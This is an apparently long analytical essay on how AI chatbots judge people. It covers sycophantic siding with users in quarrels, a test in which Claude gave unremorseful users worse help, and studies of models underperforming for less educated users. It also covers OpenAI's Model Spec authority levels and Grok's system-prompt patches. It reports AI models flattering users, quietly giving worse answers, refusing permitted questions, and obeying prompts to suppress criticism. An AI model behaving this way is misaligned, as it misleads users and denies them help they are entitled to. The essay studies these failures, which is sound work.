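Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in total, on the effects of replies that take the user's side. In two, participants imagined they had written a post that the forum had condemned, and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Half used a version instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half used one instructed to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, an earlier version of the paper).

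The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after supportive replies than after critical ones. Making amends covers apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
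| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

The experiments had no neutral group, so part of each gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The results for real quarrels are also harder to call harmful than the others, because nobody knows who was right. Someone who did nothing wrong loses little by becoming less willing to apologise. The researchers measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not whether they later made up.

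In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply, while the other half knew it came from a machine. Those who knew trusted the reply less, but it changed their views about as much. The effect was stronger among those who considered the adviser objective, and people often described the supportive versions as "objective" or "fair".

Participants also rated supportive replies as better and were 13% more likely to want to use the same adviser again. A company that trains its model on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to, and a company that made its chatbot more critical might lose users to a rival.

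### One quarrel told by both people

Klem and Peters give an example in which a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. The model's verdict is that the teenager isn't in the wrong. In the mother's version, she took a much-needed night out with her coworkers, and the verdict is that she isn't in the wrong either. Under the forum's rules, set out in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), that verdict also means that the other person is to blame, so the mother and the teenager each get a verdict that blames the other.

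Suppose each of them then apologises as often as the participants who wrote letters did, and decides independently of the other. The chance that neither apologises depends on how the judge treats them:

| Judge | Who hears that they were right | Chance that neither apologises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favours whoever asks | Both | 25% |
| Gives one consistent verdict | One of them | 12.5% |
| Criticises whoever asks | Neither | about 6% |

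A judge that favours whoever asks doubles the chance of a stalemate compared with a consistent one. (The last row isn't an ideal, because that judge would also get apologies from people who had done nothing wrong.)

Favouring whoever asks differs from a shared bias, such as the preference for younger applicants among language models that screen job candidates. If every chatbot favoured parents, they would all side with a mother against her teenager, no matter which of the two asked. An auditor could discover that bias by checking whether parents do better than teenagers. A chatbot that favours whoever asks could side with parents and teenagers equally often, so the same audit would not detect its bias.

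It also differs from having several separate judges. If the mother asked her sister and the teenager asked a school friend, they might also get opposite verdicts. But both would know their adviser was partial, and either adviser might still say something unwelcome. Separate judges can also disagree for reasons worth discussing. The sister may think a 15-year-old can cook, while the friend thinks parents owe their children dinner. The chatbot's two verdicts needn't reflect any such difference in standards, so the mother and teenager can't learn from them what they disagree about.

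A chatbot like this can find fault with the same person in many conversations, though it is not a common judge in the full sense, because its verdict doesn't follow them everywhere. If a woman falls out with three friends in a year and each asks a chatbot about it, all three may hear that she was at fault. They could take this as evidence about her character, even though the chatbot would have blamed anyone they had quarrelled with.

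People who know about this tendency can correct for it. Suppose a chatbot clears 95% of people who are in the right and 50% of people who are in the wrong. A user who starts out thinking they are equally likely to be right or wrong should be only about 66% confident that they were right if the chatbot clears them, and about 9% confident if it blames them. Criticism from a sycophantic chatbot is therefore much stronger evidence than its approval. A user can also run the two-sided test by opening a new conversation and telling the story as the other person would.

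### What a judge loses by hearing one side

Even an impartial judge could clear both people in a quarrel if it believed each person's account. Suppose ten facts matter, and five favour each person. Each of them reports all five facts in their own favour but only two of those against them. The judge will side with whoever is telling the story, because it has read five facts for them and two against. The 48% in *ELEPHANT* may therefore combine two faults, favouring the user and believing the user. The rewritten stories could have been persuasive enough for a fair human reader to clear both people too.

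The two faults need different remedies. Training a model to criticise its users more would reduce the first, but wouldn't supply the missing facts. The model could assume that everyone leaves out three facts against themselves. The two people above would then be level, five to five. But a user who had honestly reported all ten facts would lose eight to five, so this rule would penalise honesty. To avoid that, the model would have to estimate how honest each user is as well as judge the quarrel.

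A model could instead say that it doesn't know enough. The forum has a "not enough info" verdict for this, as well as verdicts for when both people or neither are at fault. But in the posts that *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* collected, 98.6% of the verdicts said only that the poster was or wasn't in the wrong. Human strangers are evidently quite willing to judge on one person's word, so this weakness isn't unique to chatbots. Because the two-sided tests allowed only two answers, they don't show how often a chatbot would ask for more information if it could.

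A chatbot can help by asking about the other person's side, even if that person never joins the conversation. It could ask what the mother would say about that evening, or whether she had said in advance that she was going out. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view in sycophantic replies than in critical ones.

Users can also describe a quarrel in the third person, without saying which of the two people they are. Cheng and colleagues tested this in *ELEPHANT* as one of several remedies, which had mixed results overall. The chatbot may then be unable to tell which person to please, but the account still contains only what one of them chose to include.

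### What friends add

A friend who knows both the mother and the teenager knows things that neither would think to type. She may know that the mother hasn't had an evening out in months, or that this was the third missed dinner that week. She also knows how each of them tells a story, so she can doubt someone who always exaggerates and believe someone who rarely complains. That solves the problem with the ten facts, since she doesn't have to be equally skeptical of everyone.

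A mutual friend who hears about a quarrel can ask the other person what happened. If she gets it wrong, she will probably find out, because she will go on seeing both of them, and she may lose a friend over it. A chatbot usually isn't corrected in this way. The user may come back to say the advice was helpful, but the person the chatbot blamed has no part in the conversation.

Friends can be loyal to one side, repeat what they heard in confidence, or pass on the opinion of whoever spoke to them first. A friend group can also share a mistake. Someone whose partner is charming in public and cruel at home may find that every mutual friend defends him, and a chatbot that takes her word may be the first adviser to believe her. If it insisted on hearing his side, it could harm her. How much a chatbot should doubt a user's account therefore depends on what the account describes, since doubting a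 report of violence is much riskier than doubting a complaint about a missed dinner.

Chatbots might also give friends fewer chances to help. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans. By the end, people who had used a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. Given a choice of reply styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. If people take more of their quarrels to a chatbot, the friends who know both sides will hear about fewer of them, and will know less when someone does ask for their advice.

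## An assistant that adjusts its help to the user's apparent character

When someone brings a quarrel to a chatbot, the chatbot judges a person who isn't in the conversation. It can also form an impression of the user, and that impression can change how good its help is, even on a task unrelated to what caused the impression.

### Five men and one letter

In *Does your AI perform badly because you — you, specifically*, Natalie Cargill, a former trial lawyer, describes a small test she ran in April 2026. She first asked Claude whether it gives less useful answers to people it considers bad, and it replied that "Claude evaluates requests, not people". She then opened five private chats with Claude Opus 4.6, each time posing as a man with an 18-month sentence for seriously assaulting his wife. Only the end of the opening sentence differed. One man called the assault the "worst mistake of my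 life", and another wrote "honestly can't say I regret it".

Cargill sent the same second message whatever Claude replied to the first. It asked for a letter telling a court that the user couldn't attend on 30 May because he had a dentist's appointment. She thinks the only correct answer is no, because the letter would make him look bad and missing court could get him arrested. She thinks he should call the dentist instead.

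| The man's attitude | Advice | Letter to the court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very remorseful | Warm warnings, an example of a valid excuse, an offer to talk through his options | No |
| Remorseful | Almost as helpful | Only if the treatment was urgent and he had evidence |
| Not stated | Similar warnings in a more distant tone | No |
| Blamed his wife | Similar warnings, but no examples of a valid excuse | Yes, with advice to show it to a solicitor |
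| No regret | Standard warnings | Yes, but short and poor |

Claude told all five men that the excuse was unlikely to work, that they shouldn't simply stay away and that they should talk to a solicitor. It also gave the two who showed no remorse what they had asked for. A researcher who counted refusals would have concluded that Claude served those two best.

It's debatable whether writing the letter was worse help, since an adult who has heard the warnings may be entitled to make his own mistake. But that doesn't justify writing it badly or leaving out the examples of excuses a court might accept.

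### What five chats can show

With one chat per condition, the test shows that this can happen, but not how often. Chatbots can answer the same message differently each time. If Claude ignored remorse and wrote the letter at random half the time, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that only the less remorseful men got letters. If Claude wrote the letter for 50% of remorseful men and 70% of unremorseful ones, a tester would need more than 90 chats with each kind of man to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

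Cargill tried a few other models and thought the pattern was fairly consistent, but she didn't tabulate the results. A commenter on her essay pointed out that Claude could run the repeats for her.

She also offers a rival explanation, that Claude was anticipating what each man wanted rather than passing moral judgment. A man who says he feels terrible seems open to frank advice, while a man who regrets nothing seems to want only his letter. That would be a form of sycophancy, like a chatbot's tendency to take a user's side when they describe a quarrel.

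Another reader pointed to Claude's system prompt. In the version for Opus 4.7, the next model, Anthropic advises shorter replies if a conversation "feels risky or off" (*System Prompts*). Anthropic kept a similar line for the later Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction like this could produce a curt letter for a man who admits no regret, even if the model would not otherwise have written one.

A larger test could separate remorse from openness to advice by including a remorseful man who says he only wants the letter and an unremorseful one who asks for honest advice. If the unremorseful man got the full warnings and the examples, Claude would seem to be responding to what people want. If he still got worse help, moral judgment would be a more likely explanation.

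### How models rate trustworthiness

There is much more evidence on how models judge people described to them. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) summarises a study by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover. They compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by five language models with the judgments of about a thousand people. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner, whether to trust a babysitter and how much to donate to the founder of a charity.

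Lerman and Dover studied three qualities that make people seem trustworthy: competence, integrity and benevolence (meaning well towards others). Both the models and the human participants favoured people who had these qualities. The humans tended to blend them into one overall impression, while the models scored them more separately. Separate scoring could be an advantage, because it makes a judge less likely to think someone incompetent just because he is unkind.

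The models also responded to details that should have been irrelevant. In decisions about money, they gave different amounts to people who differed only in age, religion or, in some cases, gender. Older people often received more, though sometimes less. In the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, all ten models favoured younger applicants, so a model's age bias may depend on the kind of decision.

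Dover said the models' biases could be more systematic and predictable than people's, and sometimes stronger. But the five models often disagreed about the same person, and some rewarded a trait that others penalised. Someone who realises they are doing badly with one assistant might therefore do better by switching to another.

### How answers change with the user

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether models treat their own users differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, they put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. All three models they tested answered the set of questions about common misconceptions less accurately for users with little education or limited English.

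Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions when a biography described the user as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same kind of question for other users, so it was withholding knowledge it had. The models tested are now old, and few people introduce themselves with such exaggerated biographies.

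A model can also infer a lot from how someone writes. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They then had 34 models each answer 5,000 of the translations, and rated each request from 1 to 4 on features such as vocabulary and organisation. A one-point drop in one feature lowered the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, so a request rated 1 on that feature would get an answer 0.12 to 0.42 points worse than a request rated 4.

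A badly organised request may get a worse answer because it is harder to understand, without the model judging the user. *Native Design Bias* (Reusens, Borchert and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating these two explanations. It found that answers to non-native speakers got even worse when the model recognised, or was told, that the user wasn't a native speaker.

Many assistants now remember facts about their users between conversations. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this by giving 15 models a test of emotional understanding. In a typical question, the model must say how Kevin will feel about an unexpected promotion. The right answer is joy, whoever the user is. When the researchers added a profile of either a privileged user or one facing hardship, 11 of the models scored significantly differently than without one. The table shows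 the share of correct answers for four of the 15.

| Model | No profile | Privileged user | Disadvantaged user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Most of Claude's loss came from having any user profile at all. It lost 10.8 percentage points with the privileged user and another 2.7 with the disadvantaged one. DeepSeek lost more from the difference between the two users. Qwen did better for the disadvantaged user, so the bias doesn't always favor the privileged one. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which models given information about the user left out useful options, and left out different ones for different groups.

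A user's job can change a model's moral judgments. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) reports on 12,000 conversations with two small models from OpenAI and Google. In each one, the user mentioned one of 20 jobs, discussed ordinary work without expressing any moral view, and then asked how wrong an act was on a scale from 0 to 100. Average ratings for breaking the law differed by up to 36 points between jobs for OpenAI's model and up to 22 points for Google's. Google's model rated killing at about 99.5 whatever the user's job, so the job mattered most for acts people are likely to disagree about.

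The researchers wanted a neutral user for comparison but couldn't create one, because in pilot tests the models assigned the user a profession even after a generic conversation. A user who reveals nothing may therefore still get an answer meant for a particular kind of person.

None of these experiments varied whether the user seemed good or bad. Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The Company You Keep*. They wrote 192 messages in which users described manipulative, self-important or callous behaviour and asked for approval. Four models pushed back in 90% of their replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never endorsed the behaviour, but its corrections were the least caring in tone. Qwen endorsed the behaviour in 23% of the mildest cases and in none of the most serious ones.

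This looks like the opposite of Cargill's result, in which the least remorseful man met the least resistance, but the requests were different. Henestrosa's users asked about the bad behaviour itself, while Cargill's man wanted help with a court date. A model could be firm about someone's conduct and still take less care over his paperwork. Henestrosa and colleagues measured whether the models corrected people and in what tone, but not how useful the answers were.

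### When a judgment should change the answer

Cargill thinks assistants should take account of what they notice about a person, but she distinguishes judgments that improve their advice from those that make it worse. A good lawyer would see that the unremorseful man is likely to make a bad impression in court and would warn him more firmly against sending a foolish letter, while a lawyer who only wanted him out of the office would write it.

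Judging a user's character can also protect someone else. If the same man asked for help finding his wife's new address, his conviction would be a good reason to refuse. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) highlights another example, the rule that once Claude has refused a request for reasons of child safety, it must treat the rest of that conversation with extreme caution.

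Protecting others justifies withholding help only where the help could contribute to harming them. Missing a court date does not make the husband less dangerous to his wife, so giving him a worse letter only imposes a penalty that no court ordered.

Another useful check is whether the assistant could tell the user what it was doing. It could say "the court may already doubt your remorse, so don't send this" or "I won't help you find her". It could hardly say that it had put less effort into his letter because it thought badly of him. When the aim is to protect others, the assistant may need to withhold exactly what aroused its suspicion, since explaining it would help a dangerous user hide it. But it can still tell the user that it has refused.

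Claude 3 Opus's refusals are a harder case, because the model sometimes said it was afraid of misleading the user. A model with that concern could still answer, for example by using plainer words and explaining more. Refusing left the user worse off than someone with a degree who asked the same question.

### A cab rank rule for assistants

Cargill wants assistants to give everyone, however unpopular, the best help they can. She bases this proposal on the English bar's cab rank rule. As she describes it, the rule requires barristers to accept any case within their competence if they are available and the fee is proper, just as a taxi at the front of a rank takes the next passenger. Under this rule, she once represented a sex offender who had a legal right to come off the register.

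The analogy is inexact because the rule, as she describes it, governs which clients a barrister takes, and an assistant already answers almost everyone. She is really asking for equal effort once the conversation has begun, which is harder to check than whether a lawyer turned someone away.

A former lawyer from the US replied that the rule was "shocking and appalling", arguing that courts might reach better decisions if the quality of representation reflected the quality of the client, and that clients do better with lawyers who believe in them. Cargill answered that some clients who look guilty are innocent, and that a court learns less if bad-looking cases get bad lawyers. The former lawyer also argued that lawyers' views are so diverse that someone will always take a worthy case. That may be true of lawyers, but the argument is weaker for assistants, because there are far fewer of them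 and most people don't try several.

Other readers objected that bad people would achieve more with equal help. This is a good reason to refuse help with harmful projects, but not to give someone worse help with everything. Suppose that 1% of users are bad actors, and that a model recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of everyone else for bad actors. About 85% of the people who got worse help would be ordinary users. Competent bad actors would also learn to sound remorseful, so the penalty would fall mainly on honest or clumsy people.

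Two more readers replied to Cargill's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One had disliked the idea of helping everyone equally, but came to think it would have good results because nobody would need to judge people morally. The other feared that the rule would make assistants too cautious. That could happen if a developer gave everyone only the help it would give the worst user. A rule that still let assistants refuse a request when that would protect other people would reduce this risk, because the developer could treat a nurse asking about overdoses differently from someone who had just threatened to poison a relative.

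One reader, who mentioned seeing the effects of incentives in clinical practice, replied that unequal help might improve people. The reader argued that a constant reason to be kinder and more careful in speech would be wonderful for society, and that people whose hateful requests worked less well could try again with less hate. Cargill accepted that many people might behave better if they had to meet Claude's standards, but she worried that they would hide thoughts they needed to examine. She also thought a person shouldn't have to pass a "mini moral interview" to use a writing assistant.

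An incentive works only if people know about it. The man with no regrets got a letter but wasn't told that another man had received better advice. If people did learn how the system worked, they might improve their manners but not their character, much as applicants in experiments by Goergen and colleagues presented themselves as more analytical to an AI. The incentive would also penalise people who sound rude because they are frightened, ill or writing in a second language. A developer could get most of the benefit by having the assistant tell the user when a message is cruel and then help as well as it can.

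### One cold lawyer and one assistant

Cargill observes that human professionals also adjust their help to a person's apparent character. Doctors turn cold towards desperate, shouting patients, and lawyers lose interest in clients who are guilty and poor. But a client can often hear the coldness in a lawyer's voice and find another lawyer, who starts without the first one's impression. A user may not notice when an assistant stays polite but leaves out an example that would have helped.

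The same person may also use one assistant for legal letters, medical questions, money and arguments at home. Suppose its full help catches 98% of serious mistakes and its reduced help catches 95%. The difference would hardly matter on a single question, but over 100 serious mistakes the assistant would miss about five instead of two. The person would be unlikely to notice, because they never see the answers someone else would have received.

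An assistant with memory can carry an impression of a user from one chat to the next, so a remark from one bad evening could affect the help Cargill's man gets for months. If the assistant had no memory, he could start a new chat, leave out the conviction and be judged without it. But some impressions recur even without memory. Someone who writes in halting English does so in every message, and the same model will react in much the same way each time.

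One of Cargill's readers similarly worried that Claude's ability to end conversations would mostly affect poor and less literate people, because they are more likely to give offence. Anthropic limits this ability to extreme cases, when repeated attempts to redirect the conversation have failed or the user asks to end it. Users can at least tell when a conversation has ended, but not when they have been given a slightly worse answer.

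However, a developer can test and retrain a shared assistant far more easily than anyone could reform a whole profession. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples, rewarding them for ignoring irrelevant facts about the user. One model's gap in favour of privileged users fell from 1.7 percentage points to 0.4. The other model's gap went from 5.5 points in favour of privileged users to 2.3 points against them. Both models also became slightly worse at following instructions.

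## What developers' rules say about judging a person

A developer must decide how its assistant should answer when someone asks for a verdict on a tenant, a boyfriend or a mayor before it can train the assistant to treat people well. OpenAI's answer is spread through its Model Spec, a long public document on how it wants its models to behave, which first appeared in May 2024 and was last updated on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it has reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

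### Who can override which rule

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The table follows the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Mowshowitz found the order of these levels fundamentally unchanged a year later. "Developers" here means the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it |
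| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The Spec and the detailed policies under it | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | A business, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI; businesses can also change the defaults |
| User | The person typing, or a default in the Spec | OpenAI and businesses; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Anyone, even by implication |

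Text with no authority, such as a web page or a document that a user pastes in, ranks below all of these. If an applicant hides the sentence "rank this candidate first" in a résumé, a model judging applicants should treat it as part of the résumé and not follow it. The rule doesn't protect against a lie about the applicant on a web page, because the model can rely on the lie without following any instruction.

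A rule's level matters as much as its content, because a root rule about judging people would apply to every conversation with every OpenAI model, while a hint could be enough to override a guideline.

### Neutrality by default

For some time, OpenAI has told its models to stay neutral on most moral questions by default and give the relevant context. Earlier versions of its Model Spec made an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery and genocide, which the model should plainly call wrong. So a model asked about Stalin could condemn the mass killings without judging his whole character. The exception is of little use for judging ordinary people, who have rarely done anything of that kind.

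Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains a strong default in the new version of the Model Spec. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. A woman who obviously hopes to hear that her brother is selfish should therefore get a balanced answer, unless she asks for the case against him. A model that followed this rule would do much better than the chatbots that cleared both people in a quarrel.

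Questions about people also tend to contain a verdict, as in "Why does my boss lie so much?" A model that simply lists reasons why bosses lie has accepted the accusation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that a revision in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

OpenAI holds back mainly because it thinks people should form their own opinions. One of the five values is human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI had already adopted a principle against steering users with an agenda in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that the company doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

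The new Spec also warns against a model that privately decides what a user "really" wants. In an example Mowshowitz quotes, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

OpenAI applied the same idea to relationships in an August 2025 post, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. If someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT is supposed to ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. This leaves the decision with the user, but if the model lists six cons and one pro, it has come close to giving a verdict on the boyfriend.

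Privacy rules still leave a model room to judge people. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on preventing exposure of private information at the root level, where nobody can override it. But a model can condemn a man based only on what his ex-girlfriend has just typed, without revealing anything she didn't already know.

His main complaint about the revision is that in many of the new examples, several principles lead to the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases, where principles conflict. Judgments of private people are often difficult for this reason, since the user's interest in a frank answer conflicts with the interests of someone who isn't there.

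### Whether "scaled exclusion" covers rejected applicants

OpenAI promises in the Spec not to let its models "be used for targeted or scaled exclusion". This promise is one of the Spec's red lines, the principles OpenAI commits to upholding wherever its models run, and it seems to address the central worry about a common judge. Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged in the new version.

A government that had a model pick out members of a minority and deny them housing would clearly cross this line. It's much less clear whether 10,000 landlords would cross it if each asked a model about their own applicants and they all ended up turning away the same people. The result would be exclusion on a large scale, but no landlord would have used the model to exclude anyone from housing in general. The words "used for" suggest that the promise is mainly about purposes.

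The model also couldn't detect the problem, because each conversation looks like a reasonable question from one landlord and the harm exists only across many conversations. OpenAI could test for it by giving its models many invented applications and checking how often the same applicants fail, as Bone and colleagues did with ten models. The red line would protect applicants better if OpenAI committed to such a test.

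### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, which the Spec prohibited. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

*SpecEval* audited 16 models from six developers against each developer's published rules. It used the developers' own models as judges, on the theory that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by that developer's own model. Even by that standard, it found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

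OpenAI has published its own test of compliance with the Spec, in which a grader model checks answers to prompts about each area of the document. OpenAI wrote the prompts and short marking instructions with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. In one example, a compliant answer consists of a single haiku.

It's harder to check whether a response passes a verdict on a person than whether it is a haiku. "His references are unusually short" states a fact, but it could lose an applicant a flat, and a grader looking for explicit opinions would miss it. An average score could also hide important failures. If a million people a week ask about someone they know, and the model stays neutral 95% of the time, it still delivers 50,000 verdicts a week. Those verdicts may well concern similar people, since the same features of a story would tend to prompt a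 verdict each time.

### xAI's rule about who deserves to die

xAI dealt with one question of this kind by adding a single sentence to a system prompt. In February 2025, users asked Grok which living American most deserved the death penalty, and it named Donald Trump. Asked a similar question about people's influence on technology and public debate, it named Elon Musk. xAI then instructed Grok to tell anyone who asked who deserves to die that, as an AI, it was not allowed to make that choice.

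Anyone can test this rule in a minute, and a grader has less room to misread it than a long document. But it was a patch for one embarrassing question. It didn't cover who is the worst person in America or who is the greatest. Nine months later, Grok answered the second of those questions with its owner's name. "Not allowed" also gives no reason, so neither the user nor the model learns what is wrong with answering.

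A better reason would be that nobody should die, or be thought to deserve death, because of a chatbot's opinion. That reason also applies to lesser verdicts, and it supports more caution when a verdict could do serious harm, when the evidence is weak, or when the person can't reply.

The same month, Grok's prompt contained the instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation. Both lines stopped Grok from saying something damaging about named people, but this one withheld evidence about two men rather than a verdict on anyone at all. OpenAI has pledged not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products (OpenAI, March 2026), which would rule out a line like this in ChatGPT.

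### How much freedom developers have

William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI, argue that the character of an AI assistant matters because so many people use it. A suspicious letting agent affects only the people who apply to one office, but an assistant brings the same dispositions to every conversation. Suppose an assistant gets five million questions a month about particular people, and a small change in training makes it speak badly of the person in an extra 1% of its answers. That would add 50,000 unfavourable answers a month, and no single user would notice the change.

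Anthropic makes a similar argument in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

MacAskill and Davidson reject the view that competition for users leaves developers little freedom to choose an assistant's character. The evidence on quarrels mostly supports them. On their websites, ChatGPT cleared both people more than twice as often as Gemini did, yet each assistant has around a billion users, so users evidently tolerate a wide range of behavior. Developers also differ in their overall approach. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap may have widened.

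Competition pushes assistants towards taking the user's side in a quarrel, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest. It has much less effect on how an assistant describes a stranger to a landlord, because the landlord probably chose the assistant for its help with email.

### A landlord asks about an applicant

Suppose a landlord called Ruth asks an assistant whether Daniel Price, who has applied for her flat, is trustworthy. She pastes in his application. He earns three times the rent, his last landlord says he left the place clean, and he paid late twice in 2024. The assistant searches the web and finds a report that a Daniel Price was convicted of fraud, with nothing to show whether he is the same man.

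| Option | What Ruth might hear |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse | "I can't assess named individuals." |
| Reticence | "Here are his income, reference and payment record. What you make of them is up to you." |
| Judge acts only | "Paying late twice was a lapse, but nothing in the application shows dishonesty." |
| Apply her standards | "You said that punctual rent matters most to you, so the late payments count against him." |
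| Several perspectives | "A cautious landlord might want a guarantor. Another might find the income and reference enough." |
| Plain verdict | "Yes, he seems trustworthy." |

Refusing protects Daniel from the assistant's mistakes, the worst of which would be mistaking him for the fraudster. But Ruth can search for his name herself. If she finds the report and nobody reminds her that many people are called Daniel Price, he may be worse off than if the assistant had helped. She also learns nothing from a refusal about how to choose a tenant fairly.

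At the other extreme, a plain verdict saves Ruth time and may protect Daniel from her prejudices. A developer could also check such verdicts against what tenants go on to do, which is harder with a balanced paragraph. But even a fairly accurate assistant would warn against many good tenants. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 applicants would cause serious trouble, and that the assistant warns against 70% of them and 10% of everyone else. It warns against 130 people, of whom 35 would have caused serious trouble and 95 would not. If every landlord in the city asks the same assistant and follows its advice, those 95 people can't rent from any of them.

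Applying Ruth's own standards avoids some of that, because a landlord who cares about punctual rent and one who cares about quiet neighbours would get different answers about Daniel. This preserves pluralism as long as landlords state different standards, but many will just ask whether he is trustworthy, leaving the model to supply the standard. Some will also have standards that an assistant shouldn't apply, such as refusing to rent to foreigners.

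Ruth's standard can be reasonable and still leave out the harm a refusal does to Daniel. Suppose a bad tenant would cost her ten times as much as losing a good one. She then does best to refuse any applicant with more than a one in 11 (9%) chance of being a bad tenant. The applicants the assistant warns against have a 27% chance, so she should refuse them all. But a good applicant who is refused also loses a home. If that loss is four times as large as Ruth's loss from turning away a good tenant, counting both raises the threshold to one in three, and she should accept them all. An assistant that reports only what is best for Ruth therefore favors her over the applicants without saying so.

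Judging acts rather than persons makes it harder to conclude from two late payments that Daniel is an "unreliable man". It also tells Ruth how serious the late payments are, which a bare list of facts doesn't. But it covers only past acts, and Ruth wants to know whether Daniel will pay next year. An assistant can't help with that without making some prediction about him. It could keep the prediction narrow, for instance by telling her that two late payments followed by a year of punctual ones are weak evidence of future trouble.

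Offering several perspectives guards against false confidence, and Shur-Ofry's principle of multiplicity would favour it. It works best when the perspectives differ over something real, such as how much risk a small landlord should bear. If the model invents a disagreement to seem fair, for example by telling Ruth that "some would say he is the fraudster", it does not help her.

If the model doesn't judge Daniel, Ruth has to weigh the facts herself. Landlords who read the same facts differently will reach different decisions, so Daniel can try another one if she turns him down. But her opinion of men with his accent can also affect her decision.

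The best answer for Ruth would probably say little about Daniel's character but be plain about his acts and the evidence. It would tell her that the fraud report may concern someone else and that she shouldn't count it unless she can confirm it. It would also suggest asking Daniel why he paid late. That takes one phone call and gives him a chance to reply, which people judged in a chat almost never get.

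### Someone afraid of a new partner

The same elements need a different balance when a woman asks whether her new boyfriend is dangerous. Suppose he has never hit her, but he reads her messages, and last week he put his hands round her throat during an argument.

Refusing to judge him would protect him from a false accusation but could endanger her life. Applying her own standards is also risky, because she may have come to believe she provokes him. Offering several perspectives could be even worse if one of them is that jealous men love deeply.

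Judging acts is by far the strongest option here. The assistant can tell her that choking is violence, that it isn't her fault and that it is a known sign of danger. Nancy Glass and colleagues found in 2008 that women whose partners had choked them had about seven times the odds of being killed by them. The assistant can tell her that and help her plan how to stay safe without deciding what kind of man he is. In England and Wales, it can also tell her about Clare's Law, which lets her ask the police whether he has a record of violence. That brings in evidence from outside the conversation without the assistant searching through his past.

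The assistant should be very reluctant to reassure her. If staying with a violent man is 50 times as bad as leaving a harmless one, leaving makes sense if the risk that he is violent is above about 2%. An assistant that has heard only her account of something like this can hardly ever put the risk that low, so it should never tell her that he seems fine.

If her story is wrong, the boyfriend may lose the relationship because of a cautious answer he had no say in. But the advice goes to one person about one relationship, and the assistant doesn't have to tell an employer or a landlord anything about him. A plain verdict that he is an abuser would be easier for her to repeat to other people, and it would add little to her safety. The cautious advice would also be of little use to a violent man posing as a frightened woman, since it contains nothing about where anybody lives.

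### A voter asks about a mayor

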